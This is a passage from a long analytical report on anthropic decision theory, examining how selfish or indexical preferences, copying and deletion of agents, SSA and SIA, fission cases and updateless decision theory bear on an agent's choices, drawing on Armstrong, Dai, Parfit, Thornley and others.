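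Even with a fixed group, the price can depend on something that seems irrelevant, as an example from Conitzer shows. Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday without knowing which day it is, and each time she sees the result of a separate fair coin toss. Suppose she sees heads. The double halfer's rule discards only the world with two tails, which leaves three equally likely worlds, so the probability that the two coins match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails, so she knows in advance that it will fall. Conitzer thinks nobody could reasonably hold such a belief. If she instead treats her waking as randomly chosen from the two, the probability stays at 1/2.

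Now suppose the experimenters let her sleep on any day whose coin lands tails. If she wakes and sees heads, treating her waking as a random one now gives 1/3, while a thirder still gives 1/2. Her own situation is the same as before, except that she no longer wakes on days when she would have seen tails. SSA's reference-class problem therefore reappears as a problem about whose winnings to average.

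The additive agent avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by anything. With Dai's 100 people, it compares a total gain of 99(1 − *x*) with a loss of *x*, and including people who gain nothing makes no difference. Similarly, Armstrong says one advantage of SIA is that it works with any reference class that contains the observers in question.

For an agent that does divide, the rule about earlier positions leaves open what happens if the agent was never ignorant. Armstrong considers this question in Bostrom's problem, in which Adam and Eve have a 50% chance of conceiving and founding a line of trillions of trillions of descendants. As in the doomsday argument, SSA makes such a large population very unlikely, so they should be almost certain that they won't conceive, whatever they do.

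Armstrong offers Adam and Eve two coupons, one that pays them £1 if they have no descendants and another that pays £1 if they do. If they are selfish and know who they are from the start, they value the coupons equally. Suppose instead that everyone starts life as a rational baby who doesn't yet know their place in history. In the world with 10²⁴ descendants, a baby is almost certainly not Adam or Eve, so it values the first coupon about 500 billion trillion times as much as the second. If the babies can make binding commitments about how they will trade, Adam and Eve keep trading at the babies' odds after they learn who they are. Otherwise, they go back to valuing the coupons equally. Armstrong finds this less paradoxical than the original problem, because an earlier commitment explains the odd behaviour.

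People who always knew which one they were could also follow the plan they would have made if they hadn't known. Armstrong suggests that this might help them trade without threats or haggling, but he is unsure whether an agent should stay consistent in this way when nobody is there to exploit it. Average utilitarians don't face this choice, because they value the first coupon far more highly in every case.

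The price in Room 1 depends on the agent's history in the same way. A psychologically selfish person who knows from her creation that she is in Room 1 could occupy only one position in each world, so she pays up to 50p for the heads ticket. If she spends even a minute not knowing her room, she has to pay up to 67p to stay consistent with the prices she accepted in that minute. Choosing the right weights therefore requires knowing what the agent was once uncertain about, as well as what she wants and knows now.

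## When copies are deleted or created

So far, every copy that made a decision also survived to carry it out. Armstrong's fifth model, the second he called hard, drops this assumption. W1 still contains one agent, which makes one shape. In W2, both agents choose a shape, but one of them is deleted at random before either can make it. The survivor then makes two shapes, the same total as before. A cross is still worth 2 in both worlds, and a box is worth 5 in W1 and nothing in W2.

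An agent that values every shape, whoever makes it, can ignore the deletion. It values crosses at 3 and boxes at 2.5, as in the additive model. But an agent that values only its own shapes has to decide whether, if it is the one deleted, the survivor's shapes count as its own.

### Who made the survivor's shapes?

Armstrong considers two goals the agent might have. The first is that "I, myself will have created a shape" be true. In W2, an agent with this goal has a 50% chance of making two crosses and a 50% chance of making nothing, so the expected value of making crosses there is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. The doubled output offsets the risk of deletion, so the figures are the same as in the fourth model. Crosses are worth ½ × (2 + 2) = 2 overall and boxes are worth 2.5, so the agent makes boxes.

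The agent might instead want its future experience to contain a maker of shapes, and regard whichever agent survives as its future. Both agents then count both crosses in W2. Crosses are worth ½ × (2 + 4) = 3 and boxes are still worth 2.5, so the agent makes crosses.

For any given choice, the physical events are the same in both cases, since the same agent disappears and the survivor makes the same two shapes. The goals differ only in whom the agent means by "I" after one of the two has disappeared.

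An agent could also partly value the survivor's shapes. If it values them at a fraction *s* of its own when it is deleted, crosses are worth 2 + *s* overall, and it switches from boxes to crosses when *s* exceeds 1/2.

### Dividing by the agents who decided

The fifth model also shows that when the number of copies changes, an impersonal replacement must divide the total by the number of agents who made the decision. In W2, the total from crosses is 4 and two agents made the decision, so an agent that wants to make the shapes itself gets 2. An observer who divided by the one agent left at the end would get 4 and wrongly predict crosses.

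The mistake is worse if the agents can choose a deletion. Suppose two agents can either each make a cross worth 2, or have one of them deleted at random and the survivor make a cross worth 3. Deletion raises the average among survivors from 2 to 3, but lowers each agent's expected output from 2 to 1.5. A commenter who discussed selfishness with Armstrong similarly argued that an average utilitarian would feed one copy to alligators if the others gained enough, but a selfish copy would take into account that it might be the one fed to them.

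Armstrong's figures also rely on the assumption, as in the fourth model, that W1 has its full value even if the agent there is only a copy. The table shows the values of crosses and boxes with and without that assumption.

| Which shapes the agent counts in W2 | Values a W1 that contains only its copy | Gives no value to such a W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those it makes itself | Crosses 2, boxes 2.5 | Crosses 1.5, boxes 1.25 |
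| The survivor's, whoever survives | Crosses 3, boxes 2.5 | Crosses 2.5, boxes 1.25 |

Boxes are the better choice only for an agent that cares about a copy that exists instead of it but not about a copy that outlives it. This combination is odd because the rule Armstrong borrowed from Nozick, to value whoever most resembles me if I don't exist, seems to cover both copies.

The preference for boxes makes more sense if it comes from the agent's beliefs. An agent that finds itself in a room can take its own existence for granted and ask what it will make. It then makes boxes under SSA and crosses under SIA, as in the fourth model.

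### What the deleted agent wants

In *Dead men tell tales falling out of love with SIA*, Armstrong varied how much a deleted agent cares about the survivor. Two agents exist, and there is a 50% chance that one of them will be destroyed. Every survivor is then offered the same bet on whether both survived. The agents choose a policy after hearing the rules but before knowing whether either has died.

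Suppose the bet is a ticket that costs *x* and pays £1 if both survived. Let *t* be the weight that an agent, if destroyed, gives to the survivor's gains and losses. Both agents survive with probability 1/2, and each is the only survivor with probability 1/4, so buying is worth

½ × (1 − *x*) − ¼*x* − ¼*tx*.

The highest acceptable price is 2/(3 + *t*). Armstrong gives three cases as betting odds:

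- If the dead agent cares about nothing, *t* is 0 and the odds that both survived are 2:1, which corresponds to a price of two thirds of a pound.
- If it cares about the survivor as it cared about itself, *t* is 1, the odds are 1:1 and the price is 50p.
- If it cares three times as much, *t* is 3, the odds are 1:2 and the price is a third of a pound.

This is the same formula as for the incubator's coupon, where *c* was the weight an agent gave to a world containing only its copy. Caring about someone who outlives you therefore affects the price in exactly the same way as caring about someone who exists instead of you. Armstrong notes that the right amount of altruism or hatred in the dead agent can produce any odds.

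He had previously defended SIA by arguing that creating extra copies and then destroying them is no different from never creating them. He now thought that the order in which an agent learns the facts could matter. If it learns that extra copies were created to be destroyed before it learns that it isn't one of them, then for a moment, as far as it knows, it might be one. A policy it adopts in that moment has to take account of what it would want if it died.

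One reader objected that betting odds stop measuring probability if the bettor's values change on death. That seems right. A survivor who has made no earlier commitment and cares only about its own winnings can apply Bayes' theorem to its survival and get odds of 2:1 in all three cases. The dead agent's wishes affect only a policy that the agent chooses while it might still be the one to die.

### What fission cases say about authorship

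Philosophers of personal identity have long discussed people who divide, or who die while a replica lives on. Some of their views directly affect which objects an agent can count as its own.

In the Branch-Line Case, Parfit imagines that he will die on Earth within days, while an exact Replica of him lives on Mars for another forty years. He accepts that the Replica is someone else, since the Replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. But he denies that his prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, because he thinks being destroyed and replicated is about as good as surviving.

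This gives an agent facing deletion a reason to care about the survivor, but it does not mean that the agent made the survivor's boxes. If Parfit's Replica builds a table, Parfit did not build it. The survivor's work can satisfy an agent that wants its projects to continue, but not one that wants to have made the boxes itself. Also, the Replica was copied from Parfit, but the agents in W2 may not have been copied from each other, so the survivor may have inherited nothing from the deleted agent.

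*Notes on can you control the past* offers the guess that two identical copies in identical rooms are both you until they observe different things, because you are a pattern and not a particular body. On this view, the survivor's boxes are the agent's own, and deleting one copy leaves their maker in existence. But an agent in the fourth model also made both crosses, so if values add up, it should make crosses there too. While the copies remain identical, "only the shape I made" excludes little.

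David Lewis took nearly the opposite approach and held that two people share a single body and mind before a division. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, argued that this could not reconcile common sense about identity with the importance of mental continuity. One problem is what their shared wish "let me survive" means if only one of them lives on. Lewis answered that the shared thought cannot refer to each person separately, so it must include the wish that at least one of them survive.

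A similar wish about shapes would be that at least one of us makes a shape. The survivor's first cross satisfies this wish, and the second adds nothing. Crosses are then worth 2 overall and boxes 2.5, so the agent makes boxes even though it counts the survivor's work as its own. Armstrong's agent makes crosses because it cares how many shapes its future contains, not just whether it contains any.

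Lewis's view also raises a question about objects made before a division. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes six people sharing a cherry pie, one of whom is due to be divided into 100 people next week. If 100 people already share that body, giving it the whole pie benefits all of them. A sixth of the pie gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and the whole pie gives 63. The 100 people would gain 31 units each, or 3,100 in total, while the other five would lose 160 in total.

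Shapes can be overcounted in the same way. Suppose one agent makes a single shape in either world, with the usual values, and will later divide in two if the world is W2. Counting each shape once gives 2 for crosses and 2.5 for boxes. Counting a shape once for each person who made it gives ½ × (2 + 4) = 3 for crosses. The agent's choice today would then depend on whether it will divide later, although each world contains exactly one shape. An observer who wants to know how much the agent produces should count each object once, however many people made it.

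Armstrong thinks we should infer a useful concept of identity from an agent's preferences instead of starting with a theory of identity, and that the concept can differ between agents. In a familiar puzzle he discusses, an old woman remembers her career as a lawyer but not her student days, although the lawyer remembered them. It is hard to say that the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but that the student is not the old woman. But the student can care about both the lawyer and the old woman while the old woman cares about only the lawyer, without contradiction. The old woman could likewise count the lawyer's boxes as her own but not the student's.

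### Choosing to create a copy

Deletion in these examples happens by chance, so the agent's choice of shape doesn't affect how many agents exist. If the choice does affect that number, the value an agent gives to its own non-existence no longer cancels out.

In an example made up for this report, an agent's output is worth 2. The agent can give up 1 of this to create a copy whose output will also be worth 2.

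| What is counted | No copy | Copy created |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 2 | 3 |
| Average output | 2 | 1.5 |
| The original's own output | 2 | 1 |

Creating the copy is better only when judged by the total. An original that doesn't regard the copy as its future loses half its output by accepting the offer and gains nothing. The agent can work out that it is the original, because no copy exists until somebody accepts the offer, so it lacks the uncertainty that made the impersonal replacement plausible in the other problems.

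To restore the uncertainty, suppose the agent judges the policy beforehand and is equally likely to be the original or the possible copy. Let *z* be the value it gives to not existing. Creating the copy is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, and refusing is worth ½ × 2 + ½*z* = 1 + *z*/2. The agent should create the copy if *z* is below 1 and refuse if *z* is above 1.

Because *z* counts only towards refusing, two physically selfish agents could agree about every coupon and every choice between boxes and crosses but disagree about whether to create a copy. A psychologically selfish agent that treats the lone original as itself compares 2 with 1.5 and refuses, so it needs no value for *z* in this case.

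For an agent that cares only about how many boxes it makes, zero is a natural choice for *z*, because an agent that never exists makes no boxes, just like one that exists and does nothing. If the agent also values existing for its own sake, by an amount *e*, that is equivalent to setting *z* to −*e*. Someone who watched it choose between boxes and crosses would have no evidence about *e*, so they could not predict whether it would give something up for a copy.

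Setting *z* also requires a way of counting agents. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, points out that theories which subtract a constant for each life depend on which lives count as the same life. Refusing to create the copy gives a total of 2 − *z*, after subtracting *z* for the one agent. If the original continues to exist beside its copy, there are two agents and the total is 3 − 2*z*. If copying ends the original and starts two new agents, there are three and the total is 3 − 3*z*. When *z* is between 1/2 and 1, creating the copy is better than refusing if there are two agents and worse if there are three, although the output is 3 in both cases.

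### When the copy is also one's future

The original may instead regard both agents as continuing its life. Whether it should create the copy then depends on whether it adds their outputs, which gives 3, or averages them, which gives 1.5.

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues against dividing a person's concern among successors. Anna can either have a life worth 80, or live an episode worth 10 and then divide into Lefty and Righty, whose lives will be worth 60 each. If each successor counts by half, the second option is worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 to Anna, so on this view she should refuse to divide.

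Thornley argues for the opposite answer. If Anna's episode worth 10 led only to Lefty, with a life worth 90, that would be better for her than staying whole, which is worth 80. Adding Righty, with a life worth 10, cannot make her worse off, because how much Lefty matters to her depends on how the two of them are related, not on who else exists. Making the successors' lives worth 60 each, instead of 90 and 10, then raises both the total and the average. So dividing is better for Anna than staying whole.

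He gives another example in which the successors' lives are bad. Lefty will have a life worth −100. Anna can add Righty, with a life worth −10, but this lowers Lefty's to −180. The average is then −95, which looks like an improvement on −100, although Lefty is much worse off and Righty's life is bad too.

The same reasoning applies to boxes. Suppose one successor will make two boxes, and Anna can add another who will make one, without giving anything up. Averaging reduces her score from 2 to 1.5, so she would turn down an extra box she regards as her own. Dividing made more sense in the halving trick, because each copy could be either of two agents but not both. Someone who expects to continue as both successors has no such uncertainty. If she instead thinks she will continue as exactly one of them, but doesn't know which, dividing is reasonable again.

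Adding also has a drawback. Thornley shows that if every successor counts fully, people with wonderful lives may have to divide into vast numbers of successors whose lives are barely worth living. Similarly, an agent that adds its successors' boxes would divide into copies that each made very few, if there were enough copies to make more boxes in total. This is less troubling for boxes than for welfare, since the agent wanted as many boxes as possible and gets them.

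Armstrong defended averaging with a case in which extra copies make no difference that anyone could detect. In it, you are an upload, a mind running on a computer, and you are about to eat a chocolate bar, stub your toe and play a game. Several computers run exactly the same program, and their number changes from moment to moment. Armstrong asked whether you should pay to have more of them running during the chocolate and fewer during the pain. lackofcheese thought you should if the copies were distinguishable, but found the question harder if they were not. An agent that makes boxes has more reason than the upload to add across copies instead of averaging, because two computers with their own tools produce two boxes, which anyone can count.

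### Paying for a third agent

Armstrong used another small model to show how preferences about cash affect decisions about who will exist. He meant it as a very simplified version of paying to reduce the risk of human extinction. The world contains two agents, and one of them, chosen at random, must decide whether to pay $*Y* to add a third. Each agent values the third agent's presence at $1 and its absence at $0, and this part of its preference is non-indexical.

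If each agent values only its own cash, Armstrong reasons that one of the three agents will bear the cost *Y*, so adding the third is worth 1 − *Y*/3. If each agent cares equally about everyone's cash, the full cost counts and the value is 1 − *Y*. When *Y* is $2, selfish agents expect to gain about 33 cents, so they add the third agent, while altruistic agents expect to lose $1, so they don't add it.

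The division by three is questionable. The third agent doesn't exist when someone has to agree to pay, so the payer must be one of the original two. For either of them, a policy of agreeing is worth 1 − *Y*/2, which is zero at Armstrong's price of $2. Dividing by three makes sense for someone who might turn out to be the third agent, but that person must also assign a value, *z*, to not existing. Refusing is then worth *z*/3, so they would agree to any price below 3 − *z* dollars. Armstrong's figures correspond to a *z* of zero.

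The selfish agents' willingness to pay also depends on choosing a policy before they know who will be asked. Once an agent learns that it would be the one to pay, it bears the whole cost, so adding the third agent is worth 1 − *Y* to it. It then refuses any price above $1, as the altruistic agents do.

The altruistic agents add up everyone's cash but count the benefit of the third agent only once, so they are not the impersonal equivalent of the selfish agents. Adding up all three agents' utilities gives 3 − *Y*, which is three times the selfish value of 1 − *Y*/3 and so has the same sign at every price. So to represent selfish agents in this model, an observer has to add up each agent's whole utility, including the part that was already non-indexical.

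## Whether an agent would keep an indexical preference

An agent that expects to have copies may be able to choose what those copies will value. If it would rather give them an impersonal preference than its own indexical one, an observer who replaces "my boxes" with "everyone's boxes" is only anticipating a change the agent would make itself.

### An egoist before and after copying

Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, considered an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy.

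Before the copying, the egoist doesn't know whether it will be the one that chooses. If it thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, the first option is worth half a unit to it and the second is worth one. If it counts both copies as its future and adds up their pleasure, the options are worth one unit and two units. Either way, it wants the chooser to pick the second option. But after the copying, the chooser knows that it is the chooser. If it is still an egoist, it picks the first option, because that gives it one unit and the second gives it nothing.

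Linked decisions solved this problem when each copy could pass its material to the other, but they don't here, because only one copy has a choice. The chooser gets nothing back for the unit it gives up, however alike the two copies are.

The egoist therefore has a reason to change its values before the copying. For this choice, each copy would only need to value the other's pleasure at more than half of its own. If the second option gave the other copy only 1.1 units, the egoist would still want the chooser to pick it, but the chooser would do so only if it valued the other's pleasure at more than about 91% of its own. To get every choice of this kind right, the egoist has to make its copies value each other's pleasure as much as their own, but it has no reason to make them care about anyone else.

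### Where selfish values could come from

Dai described three ways to design a selfish agent:

- **Perceptions.** The agent values only what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which predicts its own inputs and tries to maximise the reward it receives through them.
- **A built-in description.** The agent has a fixed utility function over worlds, which includes a detailed description of the agent itself.
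- **Narrowing values.** The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The first account fits a preference for pleasure better than a preference for making boxes. One commenter pointed out that you are connected only to your own nervous system, so you feel only your own pleasures and pains. But an agent that wants to have made boxes cares about something outside its perceptions. Another commenter cared about the number of ducks in a pond near a childhood home, and noted that someone who cared only about perceiving ducks could take a drug instead. Similarly, an agent that valued only the perception of making boxes would be satisfied with a hallucination.

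Under the third account, people become selfish because no two of them have exactly the same experiences. Identical copies do, so they keep caring about each other until they observe something different, such as their room numbers. Before that, an agent with narrowing values in the boxes-and-crosses problem counts both crosses in W2 at full value, so it makes crosses.

Dai thought the second account could not apply to humans from birth, because our brains don't come with detailed descriptions of ourselves. But people might have started out with values of the first or third kind and later changed themselves into agents of the second kind.

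### Counterfactual mugging

To test whether such values are stable, Dai used a problem that Vladimir Nesov (2009) described in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You didn't know about the offer before the toss, so you couldn't commit to paying beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again.

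Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying only costs you $100.

Dai concluded that agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay. An agent that values its perceptions is now sure it will never see the $10,000. An agent with narrowing values used to care about the version of itself that would see heads, but it stopped caring when it saw tails. Before learning the result, both would have wanted to commit themselves to paying. Neither kind of preference is therefore reflectively consistent, since an agent that has it can have a reason to change it.

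It is less certain whether AIXI itself would refuse. A commenter supported Dai's claim with a simplified version of AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each result of the toss. Once this version sees tails, it assigns the heads environment zero probability and keeps its money. Nesov replied that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate its inputs, and that it is unclear how anyone could explain Omega's offer to it in those terms. Another commenter noted that AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so it can't represent a copy of itself.

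Caring about one's copies does not fully explain paying Omega. If the coin lands heads in some other part of a large universe, paying might benefit a real copy there. But if the result depends on the quadrillionth digit of pi, it is the same everywhere, so when it is tails, no copy receives the $10,000. A person who did not yet know the digit would still want to commit to paying.

Updating can therefore make even an impersonal preference unstable. Before the toss, someone who wants money only for a charity would commit to paying Omega, but after tails, the charity would lose $100 and gain nothing if they paid. But in the copying problem, an agent that adds up both copies' pleasure wants the same option before and after the copying.

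| Agent | Choice after copying | Response to Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Values its own perceptions | One unit for itself | Refuses |
| Has values that narrow as it observes | One unit for itself | Refuses |
| Adds up both copies' pleasure, but updates on the coin | Two units for the other | Refuses |
| Adds up both copies' pleasure and follows UDT | Two units for the other | Pays |

An impersonal preference is therefore enough to solve the copying problem, but an agent will pay Omega only if it also uses the prior probabilities to choose its policy.

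### Turning "my" into a description

UDT passes both tests, but an agent has to rewrite an indexical preference before UDT can use it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short computer program in which one variable records the AI's balance. The AI never has to work out which money is its own, because Dai specified that when he named the variable.

A program for W2 would run the same agent in two rooms and record the shape made in each. None of its variables corresponds to "my shape", since that phrase would refer to the shape in a different room for each agent. The agent first has to replace "my shape" with something like "the shape made by the agent that fits this description". If two agents fit the description, it also has to decide how to count their shapes. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the lone agent in W1 is equally likely to be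 in either room.

| What replaces "my shape" | Crosses | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The shape made by whoever is in Room 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| All shapes made by agents that fit the description | 3 | 2.5 |
| The average value of those shapes | 2 | 2.5 |

The phrase "my shape" doesn't determine which of these the agent should use. Under the first version, an agent in Room 2 works for somebody else. The other two versions treat the copies equally, but they remove each copy's special interest in its own shape, and they lead to different choices about what to make.

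The same thing happens with the egoist. If it gives its copies a description that fits them both and adds up their pleasure, the chooser will pick two units for the other copy. The chooser is still selfish towards strangers, but it gives up its own pleasure for another agent that fits the description. If the egoist instead makes both copies value only the pleasure of the copy in Room 1, a chooser in Room 1 will take one unit, while a chooser in Room 2 will give Room 1 two. If the egoist is equally likely to become either copy, and either is equally likely to choose, it expects only 0.75 units from this arrangement. It would expect one unit if the chooser always gave the other copy two.

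Nesov doubted that selfish people need a detailed description of themselves. He suggested that a brain can point to the person it belongs to, the way a number stored on a computer can give a file's location. The number still leads to the right file if someone moves the whole computer, but not if someone copies the number to a machine with different files.

This is a plausible account of how people can be selfish, but it doesn't settle how UDT should handle copies. If someone duplicates the whole computer, the same number leads to a different file on each machine, and those files may later change in different ways. The number works like the word "my", so a utility function over worlds still has to specify which computer is meant.

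In a later online discussion, one participant proposed that an indexically selfish agent would want to adopt UDT with a utility function that adds up one version of its preference for every agent it might be, which is the additive replacement again. The participant recommended this only for simple worlds, and thought it became more confusing if the utility function did not distinguish between two agents that might still decide differently.

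### Which preferences are stable?

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give a formal reason to think that a fixed utility function over worlds is stable. They consider a revised version of UDT that chooses a policy covering every observation the agent might make. They assume that for every policy that includes actions modifying the agent, there is another that looks the same from the outside but modifies nothing. They also assume that the environment is fair, meaning that the agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

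Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and find this one unsatisfying. A single calculation chooses the whole policy, so the agent never has to trust a later self to make its own decision.

They also study Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time, and their proof for this version needs a further assumption. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press but tells it that this is its second try. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although pressing green both times would earn more. An agent that can get stuck like this has a reason to modify itself, so the assumption excludes such cases.

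Both proofs assume that the agent's utility function and prior are fixed. They support Dai's view that the second kind of selfish agent is stable, but an agent that values "my box" must replace "my" with a description before the proofs apply to it.

Armstrong reached a similar view after the dispute about Beluga's gnomes. He had concluded that "selfish" only partly describes a preference, and he suggested comparing the ways of completing the description by asking which would survive self-modification. He found that many non-indexical utility functions are stable, but most selfish and indexical ones are not.

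Armstrong's example is an agent that follows causal decision theory and values all its own future versions, but no other copies. Before duplication, it wants its successors to cooperate. But if each successor inherits the same kind of preference, each will value only its own future, and they will become rivals. So the agent will get what it wants now only if its successors have a different kind of preference. Armstrong thought the agent could avoid the problem by following UDT, making commitments in advance, or valuing all copies equally.

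Armstrong drew a parallel with people who care less about their more distant future. If their concern falls by the same proportion each day, today's self and tomorrow's self agree about how to weigh any two later days. With any other pattern, they can disagree, and today's self may want to restrict what tomorrow's self does. He inferred that only some kinds of selfishness are stable, so agents that start with different selfish preferences may end up making the same decisions after they modify themselves.

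Someone might regard themselves at every moment as a new person and care nothing for any of the later ones. Armstrong expected such a person to die quickly, but they would not consider this a problem. This extreme preference is stable in the sense that the person would have no reason to change what their later selves value.

### Freezing or rewinding

An agent that finds its values unstable must decide which values to fix in place. Dai thought that an AI with narrowing values would freeze its current ones, becoming an agent of the second kind. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind their values to an earlier stage. Someone who rewound to before their first observation would care about everyone and no longer be selfish. Dai also considered that someone might keep an unstable way of deciding because they value not having an alien one.

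For copies that have already separated, it matters whether an agent freezes its current values or rewinds to earlier ones. Suppose the egoist's copies have narrowing values, and one of them has just learned that it will be the chooser. If it freezes its values now, it will take the one unit for itself, but if it rewinds them to what they were just before it learned this, it will give the other copy two units. The person in Room 1 who keeps the price she would have committed to earlier is also rewinding her values, by one step.

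Dai later questioned how far back to rewind. Someone might resolve today that, if they ever become convinced of updateless reasoning, they will apply it from their present standpoint. When the time comes, they could reflect that they would have made the same resolution at 15 if they had known about the idea, and act as though they had. Dai did not see what would prevent this, or how to choose between the two starting points.

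DiGiovanni, who defends updating, answered that failing to act on a resolution one might have made at 15 would be a mistake only from the standpoint of that hypothetical earlier self. DiGiovanni denies that the earlier self's approval settles what is rational now.

### Agents that never made a commitment

DiGiovanni's reply seems strongest when following the earlier plan has terrible consequences. The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case of this kind, and *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells it. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected you to take the right-hand box, and left it empty if it expected you to take the left-hand one. The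 predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You can see that there is a bomb in the left-hand box.

Always taking the left-hand box is the better policy when judged beforehand, because it almost certainly avoids the cleaning and carries only a minute risk of death. But someone who follows that policy after seeing the bomb will burn to death to avoid cleaning up some glitter. A person who cares only about what happens to them now, and never promised anything, seems to have an excellent reason to take the other box. In one discussion of MacAskill's case, a defender of updateless reasoning did not know how to answer such a person except by showing that their indexical values were wrong.

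The forum post proposes asking separately what is rational now and what it would have been good to commit to. It compares the second question to philosophers' work on binding oneself, such as Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", in which a person carries out a plan even when doing so has become locally harmful. The post's author doubts that the separation fully succeeds, because it can't avoid metaphysical questions, but thinks it makes updateless advice easier to accept.

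The distinction removes the apparent contradiction in the case of Dai's egoist. The egoist is right to change its copies' values if it can, and if it fails, the chooser is right to take the unit of pleasure. Neither needs to have made an error, because the two have different aims.

Dai found one version of this answer puzzling. Suppose somebody cares only about the real world and is sure there is only one. Their later self knows more about that world than their earlier self did, so it is odd for the earlier self to want to overrule the later one. DiGiovanni replied that what the later self has learned changes its incentives. The puzzle doesn't arise in the same way for the egoist, because the copies want different things even when they know the same facts about the world.

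Dai also argued that most agents would eventually come from predecessors that had given up indexical values, and found it strange that almost nobody would reason in a philosophically correct way. DiGiovanni did not find this strange, arguing that those agents would choose differently because their predecessors had bound them, and that an agent without such a predecessor need not imitate them.

No earlier egoist wanted the incubator's agents to value each other's boxes, so acting on an indexical preference doesn't defeat anyone's plan. The agents may still want to change that preference. A psychologically selfish agent that expects to learn its room number has a reason to commit to its prices beforehand, and any egoist that expects to be copied has the reason Dai described.

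### A problem that Dai still considers open

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) puts indexical values first in a list of unsolved problems. Dai wrote that UDT "solves" the instability of indexical values only by assuming that the agent has no such values. Humans do seem to have them, and Dai did not know what humans should do about them. Dai was also no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

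The researcher Vanessa Kosoy was more optimistic. She thought it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, and that an agent that doesn't is irrational. She compared disagreements between copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which people put too much weight on the immediate future. Someone might prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but change their mind after 30 days, when the £100 is available at once. Kosoy thinks rational agents should settle both kinds of disagreement by negotiating with themselves until they have one coherent set of values.

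The comparison fits Dai's egoist well, because it exists before its copies and can act on their behalf. It fits the incubator less well, because two agents that know which room they are in and have never shared a past are more like two selfish strangers than one person on different days. Dai replied that Kosoy's wider research programme was at an early stage, and still considered most of the problems on the list wide open.

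Another reader suggested that an agent unsure whether it is an original or a copy should follow the original's interests. If the chooser can't tell which it is, this rule leads to the choice the egoist wanted. The first option gives the original one unit if the chooser is the original, and the second gives it two units if the chooser is the copy. At even odds, the options are worth half a unit and one unit, so the chooser picks the second. But a copy that knew it was a copy would have to serve the original instead of itself, and in the incubator neither agent is the original. A commenter objected that it isn't always clear which agent is the original. The reader answered that one could use the rule where it is clear, and otherwise ask whom the original would have named as its successor.

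UDT turns disagreements between rules for self-locating belief, such as SSA and SIA, into differences in preference. In the same list, Dai asked whether this is correct and where those preferences are supposed to come from. Dai knew of no good reason to think it was wrong, but would not consider the problem solved until someone showed which preferences are right, or that none are. An agent rewriting "my boxes" for UDT faces this question when it chooses between adding and averaging.
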